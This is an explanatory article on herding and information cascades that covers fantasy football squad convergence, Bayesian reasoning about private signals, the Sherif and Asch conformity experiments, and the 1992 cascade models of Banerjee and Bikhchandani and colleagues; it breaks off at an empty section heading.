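# Herding and imitation in choices under uncertainty, and whether skilled people converge

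## Herding, copying and independent agreement

Herding occurs when many people make the same choice because they respond to what others have chosen. An investor who buys a share after seeing colleagues buy it is herding, and so is a diner who walks into the fuller of two restaurants. Economists, psychologists and zoologists study herding mostly in choices under uncertainty, where nobody can check the right answer in advance and the crowd may be well informed or badly wrong. People also make the same choice without paying attention to each other. The two situations are hardest to tell apart among skilled people, who also agree because they are often right.

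Fantasy Premier League, an online game based on the top division of English football, is a clear case of convergence. Each participant, called a manager, gets a virtual £100 million to spend on a squad of fifteen real footballers and earns points from how those footballers perform each week. O'Brien, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Identification of skill in an online game*, collected the weekly squads of 901,912 of the top million managers in the 2018/19 season. Most squads shared a small core, which the researchers named the template team and which included at most 32 of the 624 available footballers. They measured the similarity of two squads by dividing the number of footballers in both by the number in either, so squads with ten footballers in common score 10/20, or 0.5. Average similarity was higher among managers who finished higher. Chance doesn't explain the overlap, because two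 squads picked at random from the 624 footballers would share, on average, about a third of one footballer.

The best managers' squads were already very alike in the first week, before the first match. O'Brien and colleagues write of "herding dynamics" in their summary, but in their discussion they suggest a different explanation, that managers "independently arrive at a common conclusion".

Clustering means many people choosing the same option, whatever the cause. Herding is clustering that arises because people respond to what others chose. Spurious herding looks the same from outside but comes from shared information, tastes or constraints. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, offer a test: an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others decided, but stays out once she learns that they stayed out (or the other way round). By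 that test, a manager has not herded if she looks up the leader's squad and finds the same fifteen players she had already chosen. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, define herding more broadly. They include any similarity that comes from interaction, even indirect interaction between people who have never communicated. They exclude only chance groupings and "mere clustering", where an outside factor acts on each person separately.

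The distinction matters because copying can lead a group to a choice that its combined knowledge would have rejected. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 privately think a foreign market is worth entering and 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would stay out. But they decide one at a time and see only each other's actions. If the first few to decide are optimists, some of the 80 may change their minds and invest, then more, until most of the 100 have invested. Economists call it an information cascade when each person rationally ignores her own evidence and follows earlier choices. Bikhchandani and Sharma see no such danger in spurious herding, because each person still uses what she knows.

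### Five causes of the same choice

The simplest cause of independent agreement is shared information, or the same correct reasoning from it. When interest rates jump, shares become less attractive, and many investors sell some at the same time without needing to know that others are selling.

People also learn from others' choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. An earlier refusal looks like evidence of a defect, even if the earlier patient had another reason.

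People who want approval may copy others without any evidence about quality. In an example from Hirshleifer and Teoh, a teenager may want an iPhone mainly because others talk about it, while a few mavericks dislike it for the same reason.

The reward from a choice can also depend on what others choose. There is little point in joining Facebook unless many other people join too, even for someone who doesn't care about their opinion and thinks they know nothing she doesn't.

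Finally, people can make the same choice because they have the same few options. People who order from a menu of three dishes will often order the same one. A list has a similar effect if most readers look only at the top of it. The clustering is spurious if the list is alphabetical, but if it is ranked by earlier sales, readers are indirectly following earlier buyers, which is herding.

Learning from others, seeking approval and interdependent rewards produce herding, while shared information and shared limits produce spurious herding. In practice these causes mix, as they do in fantasy football. Every manager can see last season's points and this season's prices. Some also read the same advice; O'Brien and colleagues quote an estimate that 30% of American fantasy players use outside websites to build their teams. A manager may also dread being the only one in an office league without a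 footballer everybody else owns. Footballers' prices rise with demand, so managers benefit from buying those whom others are about to buy. Each extra £1 million of squad value at mid-season was associated with about 22 more points by the end. All managers must also follow the same squad rules, which *A data-driven framework for team selection in Fantasy Premier League* (2025) lists as two goalkeepers, five defenders, five midfielders, three forwards, and no more than three footballers from one club.

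The first-week squads rule out little of this. Managers could not yet have copied others based on results from the new season, but they could have read the same websites in August.

More data of the same sort would not settle the matter, because of what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem. Manski (1993), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that a researcher who sees only how a population behaves cannot infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members unless she already knows who belongs to which reference group. Even then, whether she can infer it depends on how the traits that define the groups relate to the traits that drive behaviour. A later lecture, Manski (2006), *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains the name. Someone who knows nothing of optics and watches a person and a mirror image move together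 cannot tell whether one moves the other or some outside stimulus moves both, however many times she watches. Research on financial markets had the same problem. A summary published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticises empirical work for treating clustered trades as herding, when a common reaction to public announcements could produce the same pattern. To make progress, researchers need either to control what people can see of one another or to have a good idea of how much agreement to expect from people who see nothing of one another's choices.

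### Private signals and Bayes' rule

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick one of two urns. In urn A, two-thirds of the balls are marked a and one-third are marked b; in urn B the proportions are reversed. You draw one ball, look at it without showing anyone, put it back, and guess which urn was picked. The ball is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one decision-maker has seen. The signal's precision, written p, is the probability that it points to the right answer. Here p is 2/3. Precision is the simplest measure of skill, because a better analyst's signals are right more often.

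Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. An a ball is twice as probable from urn A as from urn B, so it multiplies the odds on A by 2. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, one a ball gives 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, and two give 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. One a ball and one b ball cancel, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. If every signal is correct with probability p, each one multiplies or divides the odds by p/(1 − p), so only the difference between the two counts matters, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. Five a balls and three b balls give the same odds as two a balls.

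More precise signals get more weight. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, work through a true-or-false question put to two informants, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The better informant's answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, and the weaker one's by 1.5. If both say "true", the odds that it is true are 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. If they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 in favor of the better informant's answer, a probability of 0.86.

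Multiplying the odds is valid only if each informant answers independently, given the truth. If the weaker informant had repeated the better one's answer, the second answer would multiply the odds by 1 and add no information. This is the simplest way that herding loses information, and the loss grows with the number of people who repeat an answer.

The same arithmetic shows who should copy whom. The 60% informant should switch when the 90% informant disagrees. The 90% informant should not switch when one 60% informant disagrees, or even when five do after each deciding alone (1.5 to the fifth power is about 7.6, less than 9), but should switch when six do. On this reasoning, skilled people in a mixed crowd should copy less than the rest. This difference disappears when everyone is equally skilled, because two independent dissenters outweigh a third person whether all three have a precision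 of 0.6 or 0.9.

### How often independent people agree

If two people choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability p, the probability that they agree is p² (both right) plus (1 − p)² (both wrong). This is 0.52 when p is 0.6 and 0.82 when p is 0.9, so skilled people agree far more often even when nobody copies. To show herding among skilled people, a study has to find more agreement than this baseline.

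The gap widens with more options because wrong answers are spread across more of them. Romney and colleagues derived the agreement rate for any number of options, assuming that people who do not know the answer are equally likely to guess any option. The right-hand column below shows the results of their formula for a hundred options.

| Probability that each person is right | Agreement, two options | Agreement, a hundred options |
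|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

They illustrate this with a quiz about tennis, on which tennis players would agree with one another more than non-players would. They also tried the idea on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They estimated how much each student knew using only how often each pair of students gave the same answer, and the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores.

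Professionals show the pattern too. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, compared each person's accuracy with how often that person agreed with everyone else. The rank correlation was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions and 0.84 for 90 forecasters of political events. Strong performers resembled one another, but weak performers did not. This fits the formula, under which a person who is right 90% of the time agrees 58% of the time with someone who is right 60% of the time, while two people who are each right 60% of the time agree only 52% of the time. The prediction holds only when the others are right more often than not. When most people are wrong, agreeing with them is a sign of error, and Kurvers and colleagues found no link between high similarity and high accuracy in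 the cases that the majority got wrong.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of copying because accurate people often agree even when they choose independently. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares image-recognition models with people, points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers in that field correct for this by subtracting the baseline from the observed agreement, then dividing by the gap between the baseline and complete agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used this correction to compare neural networks with human observers. Suppose two people who are each right 90% of the time agree 91% of the time, and two who are each right 60% of the time agree 76% of the time. The first pair's agreement looks more like herding, but the baselines are 82% and 52%, so both pairs are exactly halfway between their baseline and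 complete agreement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that the measure is undefined when both people are always right, because it divides zero by zero. Such people would agree whether or not they copied, so their agreement can't be used to detect copying.

Agreement above the baseline is necessary to show herding but not sufficient, because the formula assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, so that people get them right 90% of the time, and half are traps that they get right 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 0.6, for which the formula gives 0.52, but two people who never communicate will agree on 70% of the questions. One of the students' quiz items was such a trap. It falsely stated that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton, and a majority of the 41 students marked it true. A shared misconception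 is enough to produce that majority without any copying.

Nobody has an exact baseline for how similar fantasy football squads would be without copying, since a squad is not simply right or wrong. But managers choose from hundreds of players, and independent agreement should rise most steeply with skill when there are many options. The similarity of the top managers' squads is therefore weak evidence that they copy one another.

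### How studies measure skill

Researchers can easily set precision in an urn experiment, but it is hard to observe anywhere else, so they use stand-ins: profession (traders against students), past record, a rating such as a chess player's, or final rank in the contest under study. The choice of stand-in affects the results. Profession and experience are easy to record, but Kurvers and colleagues warn that the link between such proxies and accuracy is often poorly understood and varies with the setting. In the fantasy football data, each additional season of experience was associated with 22 more points, in a year when the winner scored 2,659, and experience accounted for only about 8% of the variation in managers' totals.

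The problem with final rank is circularity. O'Brien and colleagues sorted managers by where they finished in 2018/19 and then compared their squads from that same season. Points come from the footballers a manager owns, so managers who owned the same high scorers finish near each other at the top. Even if everyone picked squads at random, the leaders would show some of this similarity without any skill or copying. Sorting managers by their results in earlier seasons would remove the circularity, but the sorting would be rough because points in one season correlated with points in the next at 0.42 across about three million managers.

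## Conformity experiments from the 1930s onwards

Long before Manski named the reflection problem, psychologists avoided it by controlling what each person could see of the others. They ran conformity experiments, which measure how far people shift their answers towards a group's.

### Sherif's moving light

A still point of light in a completely dark room seems to wander. *Autokinetic Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes this illusion partly to tiny eye movements. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) used the illusion to pose a question that nobody could settle by looking harder. He tested 19 people one at a time, asking each for 100 estimates of how far the light moved. Each person settled into a personal range, and their median estimates ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

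Sherif then formed eight pairs and eight trios, whose members called out their estimates in the dark. None of them was secretly working for him. In half the groups, people judged alone first and then together on three later occasions. The medians in one pair were 6.8 inches apart when the two judged alone, 1.5 inches in their first joint session and 0.3 inches in their last. The other groups started together and agreed almost at once. When their members later judged alone, no two medians from the same group differed by more than an inch, which suggests that people believed the group's figure rather than just being polite. This was herding, although only about a quarter of participants thought the others had influenced them.

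In their first session, all three members of one trio most often reported, correctly, that the light had not moved. One of them asked afterwards whether it was really moving, because it had never crossed a finger he held up in front of it. Sherif thought the group had formed around one member, who was president of his college fraternity and manager of the football team, and he took this as a hint about prestige. But the man who held up his finger also had better evidence than the others. Sherif told the trio to keep still next time, and each member's most common answer rose to four inches.

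### Asch's lines

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested what people do when a group contradicts what they can plainly see. Each of 123 male students joined a group of apparent volunteers who were in fact confederates, following the experimenter's instructions. The group members took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, with the real participant answering second to last. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was off by between 0.75 and 1.75 inches.

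On those 12 comparisons the participants answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. A control group of 37 students, who wrote their answers without knowing anyone else's, was wrong 0.7% of the time. Of the 123 participants, 29 never gave a wrong answer and six gave one every time.

People usually cite these results as evidence that independent judgment is weak, though almost two-thirds of the answers were correct. A British Psychological Society article describes a survey of 20 textbooks, of which 16 mentioned that 75% of participants went along with the majority at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied it at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) makes the same complaint about selective emphasis.

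*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports variations on the experiment with different numbers of confederates. Participants were wrong 3.6% of the time against one confederate, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more made little difference, and the error rate against fifteen was 31.2%.

A single ally mattered far more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave correct answers, participants made a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell when the dissenter was wrong, by about a third if the majority chose the worst line and he chose a less bad one, and to 9% if his choice was even worse than the majority's. A wrong dissenter gives no direct evidence for the right line, but he shows that people in the room can be wrong and that someone can disagree without consequences. Asch also had a truthful ally join the majority after six comparisons, and participants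 then went wrong about as often as those who had never had an ally.

Yielding to the group could be reasonable. People judging alone were right more than 99% of the time. If a participant thought that everyone else was honest, saw as well as he did and answered independently, by Bayes' rule he should have switched whenever two or more people agreed against him. By that standard, participants yielded much too rarely.

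A majority's agreement is weaker evidence if its members were copying, because seven people who repeat the first speaker add nothing to what he said. Several participants suspected this. One who had gone along with the majority five times told the interviewer, "A lot of them just copied what the other one said." Some who never yielded had the same suspicion and took it as a reason to stand firm. So at least some of the yielding had little to do with how much evidence people thought the majority had.

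### Informational and normative influence

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave the two motives their usual names. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a person can say something she does not believe to please her friends, or believe an opponent whom she has no wish to please.

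Private answers help to separate two reasons for conforming, fear of disapproval and the wish to learn from others, because anonymity removes only the first. Asch had 14 students write their answers down while the confederates still spoke aloud, and errors fell from 36.8% to 12.5%. Deutsch and Gerard put participants behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's choices. These participants made an average of 5.92 errors on 24 comparisons, against 7.08 for participants who sat face to face with three confederates.

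If private answers removed all the normative influence and nothing else, that influence would account for about two-thirds of the errors in Asch's experiment but only a sixth in Deutsch and Gerard's. Neither fraction is very reliable, because the groups were tiny and the privacy was incomplete. All but one of Asch's 14 writers assumed he would compare their answers with the majority's, and many of the people behind partitions did not realise they were anonymous. With full privacy, both error rates would probably have been lower, so these experiments more likely understate normative influence than overstate it.

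Deutsch and Gerard also told some of the anonymous participants that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to an average of 12.47 out of 24, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 people assigned to teams mentioned feeling obliged to the others, and none of those without a team did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. But they introduced the team and the prize together, so the experiment cannot show how much effect either would have had alone.

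Participants made fewer errors when they wrote down an answer before seeing anyone else's. Behind partitions, those who wrote on ordinary paper made 1.37 errors on average, compared with 5.92 for those who wrote nothing, even though they didn't sign the sheet and knew that nobody would collect it. Others wrote on a child's pad that erases the words when its plastic cover is lifted, and they averaged 3.90 errors. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink on paper felt like a public commitment, but writing on the pad still kept people from misremembering their first answer.

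The effect of group size might also help to tell the motives apart. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, describes an argument that the first person to disagree with you provides the most information, while each further person mostly repeats it. Disapproval works differently, because disagreeing with three people is embarrassing in a way that everyday disagreement with one person is not. Asch's error rates jumped at the second and third opponents, which looks more like embarrassment but also fits Bayes' rule, since it takes two equally good judges to outweigh your own view. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 125 experiments, Bond found that the effect of group size depended on whether people answered publicly or privately.

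### Difficulty and money

Asch's participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Paying people for correct answers should weaken normative influence, because they would lose money by agreeing with a group they think is wrong. The effect on informational influence depends on how good a person's own evidence is. Payment should make people rely more on their own eyes when they can see the answer, and more on others when they can't.

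*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) reports an experiment in which 90 participants did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 by finishing in the top 12% for accuracy. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Fear of disapproval alone cannot explain that increase, so at least some of the people who conformed on the hard task were probably trying to answer correctly.

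In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and repeated Asch's experiment with five confederates. Participants made errors on 33% of the comparisons on which the confederates were wrong. When they were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. The stakes were small, since yielding all six times cost six francs and everyone received 20 for taking part. In the unpaid group, the error rate ranged from 10% on one comparison to 47% on another. Nobody judged the lines alone, so a few of the errors on the harder comparisons may have been simple misjudgments.

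Other experiments that paid participants had conflicting results. Franzen and Mader cite one by Fujita and Mori in which conformity vanished when individuals were paid for accuracy, but only ten people were in that condition. They also cite an online experiment in which Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions. Higher pay made people choose the popular answer more often. This may well be sensible, because the popular answer to a trivia question is often right and most people have little other information.

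In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries that used Asch's line-judging task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and was higher in countries with more collectivist values. Franzen and Mader report an average error rate of 25% among the 44 closest replications. The lines are presumably as easy to judge in one country as in another, so these differences more likely reflect how people feel about disagreeing, or how much they trust a group, than how well they see.

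### Do competent people conform less?

If people follow others for information, those whose own information is more precise should follow less. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, lists doubt about one's own ability among the things that promote conformity. There is little direct evidence on ability, and most of what follows comes from Franzen and Mader's review. Crutchfield found in 1955 that more competent people conformed less, but he tested only 50 people, and his staff had rated their intelligence by impression. Iscoe, Williams and Harvey found no link between school records and conformity among schoolchildren counting metronome ticks. Uchida and colleagues found that pupils aged 12 to 14 with better marks conformed less.

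Franzen and Mader gave their participants a short intelligence test made up of visual patterns. Neither the scores nor self-esteem had a statistically significant relation to conformity. Asch had been puzzled by a similar result at three colleges. Error rates were 33% at a selective private college that taught its students to think for themselves, 39% at a teachers' college with weaker students and 43% at a large city college, and the differences were not significant. He noted that students at the private college often faced a majority of friends and acquaintances, which complicated the comparison.

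None of this is a good test of the prediction. Intelligence and school marks don't measure precision, and a clever student judges the length of a line no better than anyone else. In Asch's task nearly everybody was right when alone, so there was almost no difference in skill to study. A proper test would have to measure how accurate each person is alone, on a task where people differ, and then see who follows the group.

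Asch found that participants who yielded often were less sure of themselves and more likely to call the comparisons difficult, but he asked them afterwards, when difficulty was a convenient excuse. Deutsch and Gerard varied the difficulty directly by removing the lines before anyone answered. The same people then made 2.60 errors out of 12 on average, compared with 2.20 when the lines stayed in view. People therefore followed the group slightly more when their own evidence was weaker. Skilled people should follow less for the same reason, but the experiment did not compare people of different skill.

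### What a staged majority leaves out

Asch's experiment is convincing about cause because his confederates had agreed on their answers beforehand, so the participant could not have influenced them, and no shared evidence pointed to the wrong line. Because the answers were scripted, however, Asch never observed a herd forming. His wrong majorities would hardly ever arise among people answering honestly. At the error rates he measured, the first speaker would be wrong 0.7% of the time, a second would then join him 3.6% of the time, and a third would join them both 13.6% of the time. All three would be wrong about once in 30,000 comparisons.

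The experiment was also staged so that following the group would be a mistake. On the six comparisons where the confederates told the truth, participants agreed with them almost every time, but nobody counted that as conformity. Outside the laboratory, a unanimous group is usually right about the length of a line, so deferring to such groups might be a good habit. Sherif's groups did form by themselves, but apart from the man with the finger, nobody in them had any useful evidence to share. Testing whether following others helps requires a setting in which the early choosers are trying to be right and have some evidence of their own. Economists began to model such settings in 1992.

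## The theory of information cascades, 1992 to 2000

In 1992, economists showed that a group can settle on the wrong option even when everyone in it reasons correctly and cares only about being right. Earlier explanations of why people behave alike had mostly relied on social pressure or on rewards that depend on what others choose. The basic models in Banerjee (1992), *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use neither. In these models, people choose one after another, and each person sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew.

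Banerjee's example has two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each of 100 diners also has an equally reliable private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one diner whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner can infer her signal from her choice. It cancels his own, which favours B, and leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so he goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his signal, so the third diner learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

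If the second diner had followed his own signal, the third would have learned of it and chosen B, and so would everyone after her. He makes the best choice he can for himself, but those after him don't learn what his signal was. Banerjee calls this a herd externality.

### How a cascade starts

The two urns from earlier, with a precision of 2/3, illustrate the steps. This time people take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce a guess. Everyone hears all the earlier guesses.

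The first person guesses the urn that her ball favours. If she says A, everyone knows that she drew an "a" ball, so the odds on A are 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

If the second person also draws an a ball, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and he says A. If he draws a b ball, the two balls cancel and both guesses are equally good. Suppose for now that people in this position follow their own ball, so he says B. His guess then reveals which ball he drew.

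If the first two people disagreed, the third is in the same position as the first. If both said A, she knows that each drew an a ball, so before she draws, the odds on A are 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. An a ball would raise them to 8 to 1. A b ball would lower them only to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, so she should still say A. Since she will say A whatever she draws, she is in an information cascade.

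The fourth person learns nothing about the third person's ball from her guess. He knows about the same two a balls, reasons in the same way and says A, and so does everyone after him. The thousandth person has heard 999 people say A but has no more evidence from them than the third person had from two.

### How often the crowd is wrong

Under these rules, people in effect guess in pairs until both members of a pair agree. With a precision of p, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise their guesses cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. When p is 2/3, both are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9. Some pair will eventually agree, and it is four times as likely to agree on the right urn as on the wrong one, so the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is 1/5. For any precision,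 the chance of a correct cascade is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), a formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues give in their later survey.

In 1992 they assumed instead that people toss a coin when their evidence ties. Two A guesses in a row are then weaker evidence, because the second person may have drawn a b ball and tossed for it. If the urn really is A, the first two people both say A with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/6), or 5/9, and both say B with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/3), or 2/9. The chance of a wrong cascade rises to 2/7. Tossing a coin doesn't reduce the second person's chance of being right, but people after him can infer less about what he drew.

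The same calculations for other precisions give these chances of being wrong:

| Precision | Choosing alone | Cascade, own signal breaks ties | Cascade, coin breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

People in a cascade do better on average than they would alone, but far worse than they could by pooling their information. If 101 people with a precision of 2/3 told one another which balls they had drawn and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

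Among groups of equally skilled people, the more skilled groups also fall into cascades sooner, as Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out. If people follow their own signals when the evidence ties, a cascade starts as soon as both members of a pair agree, and skilled people agree more often. On average, 3.8 people use their own signals before a cascade starts when p is 0.6, but only 2.4 do when p is 0.9. Although the more skilled groups herd earlier, their herds are usually right.

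Herds can form around a wrong choice when there are many options too. In Banerjee's full model, one point on a line is right and all the others are worthless. Each person may receive a tip, which is either correct or a random point. Someone without a tip copies an earlier person who seems to have had one, and more people then make the same choice. If half the people get tips and half the tips are correct, Banerjee's formula gives a probability of 1/3 that nobody ever picks the right point, however large the group. If everyone chose without seeing the others' choices, about a quarter would pick it.

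How much information is lost depends largely on how finely people can express what they know. If people in the urn game announced a probability instead of A or B, each announcement would reveal the ball that person had drawn, and no evidence would be lost. Banerjee makes the same point about people who estimate a quantity. Their guesses converge on the truth because a guess can move a little in response to every new signal. He adds that many real choices are coarser, such as choosing a machine that comes in only a few sizes.

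One remedy is to stop early choosers from seeing one another's choices. Banerjee showed that a large enough group is better off on average if its first few members choose blind. If the first 11 people in the urn game do so, their majority is right 88% of the time, so everyone from the twelfth onwards can be right at least that often. The first 11 are worse off, because each of them is right only 67% of the time. Overconfident people can provide the same benefit by accident. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that someone who overrates her own signal will follow it when she ought to copy others, and that later people learn from her choice.

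### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small piece of news can undo it, however many people have joined. Suppose 1,000 people have said A, and then someone draws a b ball in full view of everybody. The odds on A fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. If the next person privately draws a b ball, her evidence is evenly balanced, so she follows her ball and says B. Others can therefore infer her ball from her guess, which they could not do during the cascade. If A was the wrong urn, the group now has an 8 in 15 chance of ending up in a cascade on B. If A was right, the chance is 1 in 15.

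Cascades are even weaker when people toss coins to break ties. The odds on A are then 5 to 2, and a public hint that is right 60% of the time is enough to make people use their own balls again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public signals would help people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public signals, 81% of groups are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. An average of one public signal per thousand people, as reliable as a private one, raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

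Fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of herding. A cascade gets no stronger as more people join it, whereas a herd gets harder to break as it grows if people conform because they fear disapproval or because an option becomes more useful as it spreads.

Real examples are harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a wrong cascade may have formed and then reversed in a New Mexico village where 84 farmers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. But farmers who had eaten the corn had direct evidence about it, and would probably have dropped it even if they had ignored their neighbours.

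A public announcement can also do harm if it comes before anyone has chosen. If it is slightly more reliable than a private signal, the first person will follow it whatever her own signal, and so will everyone else, so their choices never reveal their private evidence. For this reason Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that health authorities should hurry to publicise sketchy findings, such as early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol.

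### When the most skilled person goes first

A slightly better first mover has the same effect as an early announcement. Suppose the first person in the urn game has a precision of 0.70 and everyone else has 2/3. If she says A, the odds on A are 7 to 3. If the second person then draws a b ball, the odds halve to 7 to 6, so A still has a probability of 0.54 and he follows her. Everyone after him does the same, and the group is right 70% of the time. Her small advantage makes the group less accurate, since it would have ended up right 80% of the time if she had been no better than the others and people had followed their own signals when the evidence tied.

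The size of the loss depends on what people do when the evidence ties. If they toss coins, a group of equals is right 71% of the time and the better leader does hardly any damage. But some loss remains even when the second person never faces a tie. If the first person's precision is 0.65, slightly below everyone else's, the second person always follows his own ball, and the group is right about 76% of the time, compared with 70% under the better leader. An expert who is much better than the rest does help by going first. One with a precision of 0.9 would produce a herd that is right 90% of the time.

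Moving the expert back one place recovers most of the loss. If the person with a precision of 0.70 goes second, the first two guesses each reveal a signal, and the group ends up right 78% of the time. Some courts have used this idea. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from least to most senior, and that US Navy courts have a similar practice.

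When people can choose when to act, the most skilled may well act first, because they have the least to learn from waiting to see what others do. In a 1997 model by Zhang, which the survey describes, nobody knows how skilled anyone else is. Everyone waits until the most skilled person acts, and then the rest copy that person at once. A profession that behaved this way would reach agreement within moments, based on only one person's evidence.

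A skilled person who arrives late, by contrast, may break away from a cascade, because people with more precise signals should rely on them more. If the cascade puts the odds at 4 to 1 on A, a person with a signal for B should follow it only if her precision is above 0.8. At 0.9, her signal makes the odds 9 to 4 in favour of B, so she chooses B. Later people should give weight to her choice, since someone who defies a crowd probably has strong evidence. The survey cites Callander and Hörner's result that, when people differ in skill, someone who sees how many chose each option but not in what order may do best to follow the minority, because its members may be well-informed latecomers.

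According to the theory, experts have reason to go against a crowd of novices but not against one another, because two experts who agree still have more evidence between them than a third who is equally skilled.

### When some signals are very strong

In the urn game every ball is equally informative, so once the crowd's evidence outweighs one ball it outweighs any ball. Real evidence varies more in strength. Most diners know little about a restaurant, but one may have worked in the kitchen. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, worked out when this variation corrects a wrong herd. Private signals are bounded if there is a limit to how strong they can be, and unbounded if some can bring a person arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction. When everyone wants the same thing, a wrong herd can last forever if signals are bounded, but eventually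 ends if they are unbounded.

Suppose, for example, that each person receives a number s between 0 and 1, which is the probability she would give to A on that evidence alone. High numbers are more common if A is right (density 2s), and low numbers are more common if B is right (density 2(1 − s)). When earlier choices imply odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A, a person chooses B only if her number is below 0.2. That happens 36% of the time if B is right and 4% if A is right.

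When the odds are 4 to 1 for A, a person is therefore nine times as likely to break away if A is wrong as if A is right, so breaking away shifts the odds to 9 to 4 against A. Going along is also evidence, because the person might have broken away, and it raises the odds on A to 6 to 1. Even when the odds reach 99 to 1, a person will still break away about 2% of the time if A is wrong, but only once in 10,000 times if A is right. The crowd's odds therefore keep moving until they settle on the truth, whereas in the urn game they stop moving once a cascade has started.

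This result is less reassuring in practice because, if very strong signals are rare, a wrong herd can last so long that nobody could tell it from a permanent one. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could show whether extremely rare, extremely strong signals exist.

Small costs can also stop people from gathering evidence. If drawing a ball from the urn costs a penny, the second person has no reason to draw one. An a ball would confirm the first person's guess of A, and a b ball would leave him indifferent, so neither could improve his own guess. Everyone then copies the first person, and the group is right only 67% of the time. Even unbounded signals do not help if people have to pay for them and stop paying once the crowd seems reliable enough.

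People may also have different tastes. Smith and Sørensen showed that a group with mixed tastes can stop learning without herding, which they call confounded learning. Suppose some diners like hot food and others like it mild, and nobody knows which kind a new restaurant serves. A newcomer who sees half the earlier diners go in may be unable to tell whether they were mainly people who like hot food or people who like mild food. If both explanations fit equally well, later choices teach nobody anything, and some diners of each type keep going in while others stay out.

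### Followers who count copies as evidence

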